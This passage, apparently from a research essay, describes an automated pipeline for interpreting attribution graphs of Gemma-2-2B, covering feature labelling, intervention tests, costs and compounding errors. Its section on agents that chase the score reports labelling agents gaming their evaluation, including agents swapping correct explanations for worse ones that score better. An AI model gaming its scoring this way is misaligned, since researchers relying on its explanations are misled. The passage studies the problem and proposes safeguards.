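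The agent can do this without searching a huge body of text. Liu and colleagues also tried placing single vocabulary tokens in short templates, such as "The" followed by the token, to see which ones activate a feature. Descriptions refined from this evidence had an Input score of 88.5%, compared with 91.4% for those refined from Neuronpedia's examples. The loss is small, and the method suits a graph because only a few features need study.

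Their agent also keeps notes on what fixed earlier descriptions. With these notes, the share of new features that passed all three of its tests rose from 58% to 92%. A pipeline that runs on many graphs could keep similar notes, but it would also carry over any bad practices that happened to score well.

The next step is to write a claim about the feature's role that names its drivers, its effects and its scope. For "Texas" it might read as follows:

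When Gemma-2-2B is asked for the capital of the state containing a Texan city, its "Texas" features get most of their input from the city's name. They activate "say Austin" features, which make "Austin" more likely. The "Texas" features do not determine that the answer is a capital.

The last sentence is useful because it names a result that would prove the claim wrong, which is that suppressing the "Texas" features also stops the model from naming capitals. Arora and colleagues can automatically generate the parts about the city's name and "Austin", but the part about "say Austin" features has to come from the edges.

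### Predicting and running the test

Before anyone changes a feature, the pipeline records what the claim implies:

- Suppressing "Texas" should weaken the "say Austin" features and make some other state capital the top answer.
- Replacing "Texas" with "California" should produce "Sacramento".
- On the prompt that asks for the state, suppressing "Texas" should make the word "Texas" less likely.
- Questions that have nothing to do with Texas should keep their answers.

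It also has to record the strength of each change, the layers it covers and the result that would count as a failure. The predictions shouldn't include exact effect sizes, because graphs predict those poorly. A fall in "Texas" after someone suppresses "Dallas" shouldn't count as a success, because the patching method nearly guarantees it.

The test uses the original model. For comparison, the pipeline makes equally strong changes to the same number of other active features, matched for layer and influence. "Sacramento" should appear with the "California" features but not with the matched ones. Losing "Austin" would be much weaker evidence, since Birardi and Paulo found that changes to random features often remove the original answer too.

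Hanna and colleagues have already made this swap work on Gemma-2-2B. If an agent repeated it, we would learn that the pipeline runs, but not much about the model.

The last step is to try cities that played no part in choosing the features, such as Houston, El Paso and Lubbock. If the predictions held for 20 cities out of 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, because

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

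A claim that fails 14% of the time would still pass all 20 tests about once in 20 attempts. Failures would help narrow the claim. It might hold for large cities but fail for small ones, perhaps because the model uses different "Texas" features for them. The pipeline should therefore test groups of features that play the same role, as well as the single features it first found.

### What it would cost

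Labelling agents cost much more per node than one-shot annotation. The costs below are for an 80-node graph and for eight nodes selected from it.

| Method | Per feature | 80 features | 8 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot annotation, GPT-5 mini | Under $0.001 | $0.03 to $0.06 | Under $0.01 |
| InterpAgent, GPT-4o mini | $0.006 | $0.49 | $0.05 |
| InterpAgent, GPT-5.4 (projected) | $0.12 | $10 | $1 |
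| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.39 to $1.70 | $31 to $136 | $3 to $14 |

The projected cost for InterpAgent is probably too low. The same projection gives $0.002 per feature for GPT-4o mini, but the measured cost was about three times that. If the error is similar for GPT-5.4, a full graph would cost about $33, close to the lower figure for Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent.

For a single graph, even $136 may be less than the cost of a researcher's time. The price difference matters in a search over many graphs, like the one through Wikipedia. One-shot annotation of 1,000 graphs would cost $30 to $60. Using Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent on every node would cost $31,000 to $136,000, and using it on eight nodes per graph would cost about $3,000 to $14,000. It makes sense to annotate everything cheaply first, then use agents only on the nodes that a claim depends on.

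The pipeline can save some of this work by storing the description of what activates a feature and reusing it whenever the feature appears in another graph. The "Texas" features, for example, would appear in the graphs for many prompts about Texan cities. The claim about a feature's role can't be reused in this way, because it depends on the prompt.

If the agent examines only the eight selected nodes, it may also miss the part that matters when the mechanism depends on many weak features, or on one whose provisional label is wrong. To reduce this risk with little extra work, the agent can test a few random nodes from outside the selection and see whether the results change its explanation.

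### Agents that chase the score

Parkhamchuk and Payne report that everything they tried drifted towards satisfying the scoring method instead of producing better explanations. In several runs, their agent found a correct explanation and then kept revising until it had a worse one. A tracing agent scored on successful predictions would have a similar incentive to make safe ones, such as that strongly suppressing the "Texas" features will make "Austin" less likely.

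The pipeline can reduce this problem by keeping the final test separate from anything the agent can optimise. An agent writes the claim, and a separate program runs the interventions on prompts the agent hasn't seen. The score should count only results that the matched controls don't produce. The pipeline should also reject any claim without a completed causal test, a rule that would have rejected the claims from more than half of the Claude Code runs.

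There are two practical limits. First, many of the judgements still come from language models, which sometimes disagree with one another. When Liu and colleagues had a second model judge the same descriptions, it agreed with the first on 87% of pass-or-fail decisions about outputs and 80% of those about the connection between input and output. Second, if researchers keep adjusting the agent's instructions after seeing the test results, the hidden prompts gradually stop being a fair test.

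### Labels that bias the reading of a graph

Someone who sees "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin" in a graph will naturally read them as a chain, even if most of the influence on the answer takes another path. A language model will do the same, and it may also remember the published result, because the Dallas question is one of the best-known examples in the field. That makes the question a poor test of an agent, though it still illustrates the pipeline well.

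One remedy is to split the work between two agents. The first sees the edges and their strengths, with numbers in place of feature labels, and reports the main paths. The second labels the features on those paths without seeing the prompt or the answer. The pipeline combines the paths and labels only after both agents finish. Researchers can also show an agent a graph with shuffled edges, much as Haklay and colleagues shuffled their experimental results. If the agent still describes a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, it isn't basing its description on the edges.

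Hiding labels leaves a graph of numbered nodes that is hard to explore, because people and agents use labels to decide where to look. It also can't remove every clue, since the tokens at the edges of the graph often reveal the topic. Questions about unfamiliar behaviour would protect better against memorised answers, which is why Khan and colleagues left the name task out of their benchmark. But with an unfamiliar circuit, nobody has a trusted answer to check the agent against.

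### Errors that pass from one step to the next

A mistake in an early step can make every later step wrong. If pruning removes the direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", no labelling agent will study that path, the role claim will omit it, and the predictions will be based on the false premise that the only route runs through "Texas".

Errors add up quickly across the steps. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first five steps is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. All five will then be right in about 59% of cases (0.9⁵). Even if the intervention test passes 90% of correct claims, how much we can trust a claim that passes depends on how often the test also passes wrong ones.

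| Wrong claims that pass | Correct claims passed, of 100 | Wrong claims passed, of 100 | Share of passed claims that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53 | 4 | 93% |
| 50% | 53 | 21 | 72% |

A demanding test can therefore make up for many earlier errors, but more than a quarter of the accepted claims are wrong when the test is easy. In practice the errors won't be independent, because if the transcoder has learned a shortcut that the model doesn't use, the graph, the selection of nodes and the claim will all reflect it.

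Keeping a record of every step helps trace a failed prediction to its source. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent lost early findings in long runs until they gave it a tool for saving them, and its explanations improved when it reread the saved findings before writing. The record should also include tests that never ran. When HyVE runs out of attempts, it moves on and keeps its last proposal as a tentative explanation. Unless a pipeline marked such a proposal as untested, it would pass a guess to the next step as a finding.

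Rebuilding the graph with a different transcoder or pruning threshold can catch errors that come from one choice of tool, but not errors that all the available tools share. If no transcoder for the model has a feature for some step of the computation, every graph will show an error node there or a path that goes around it, and a person will have to notice that something is missing.
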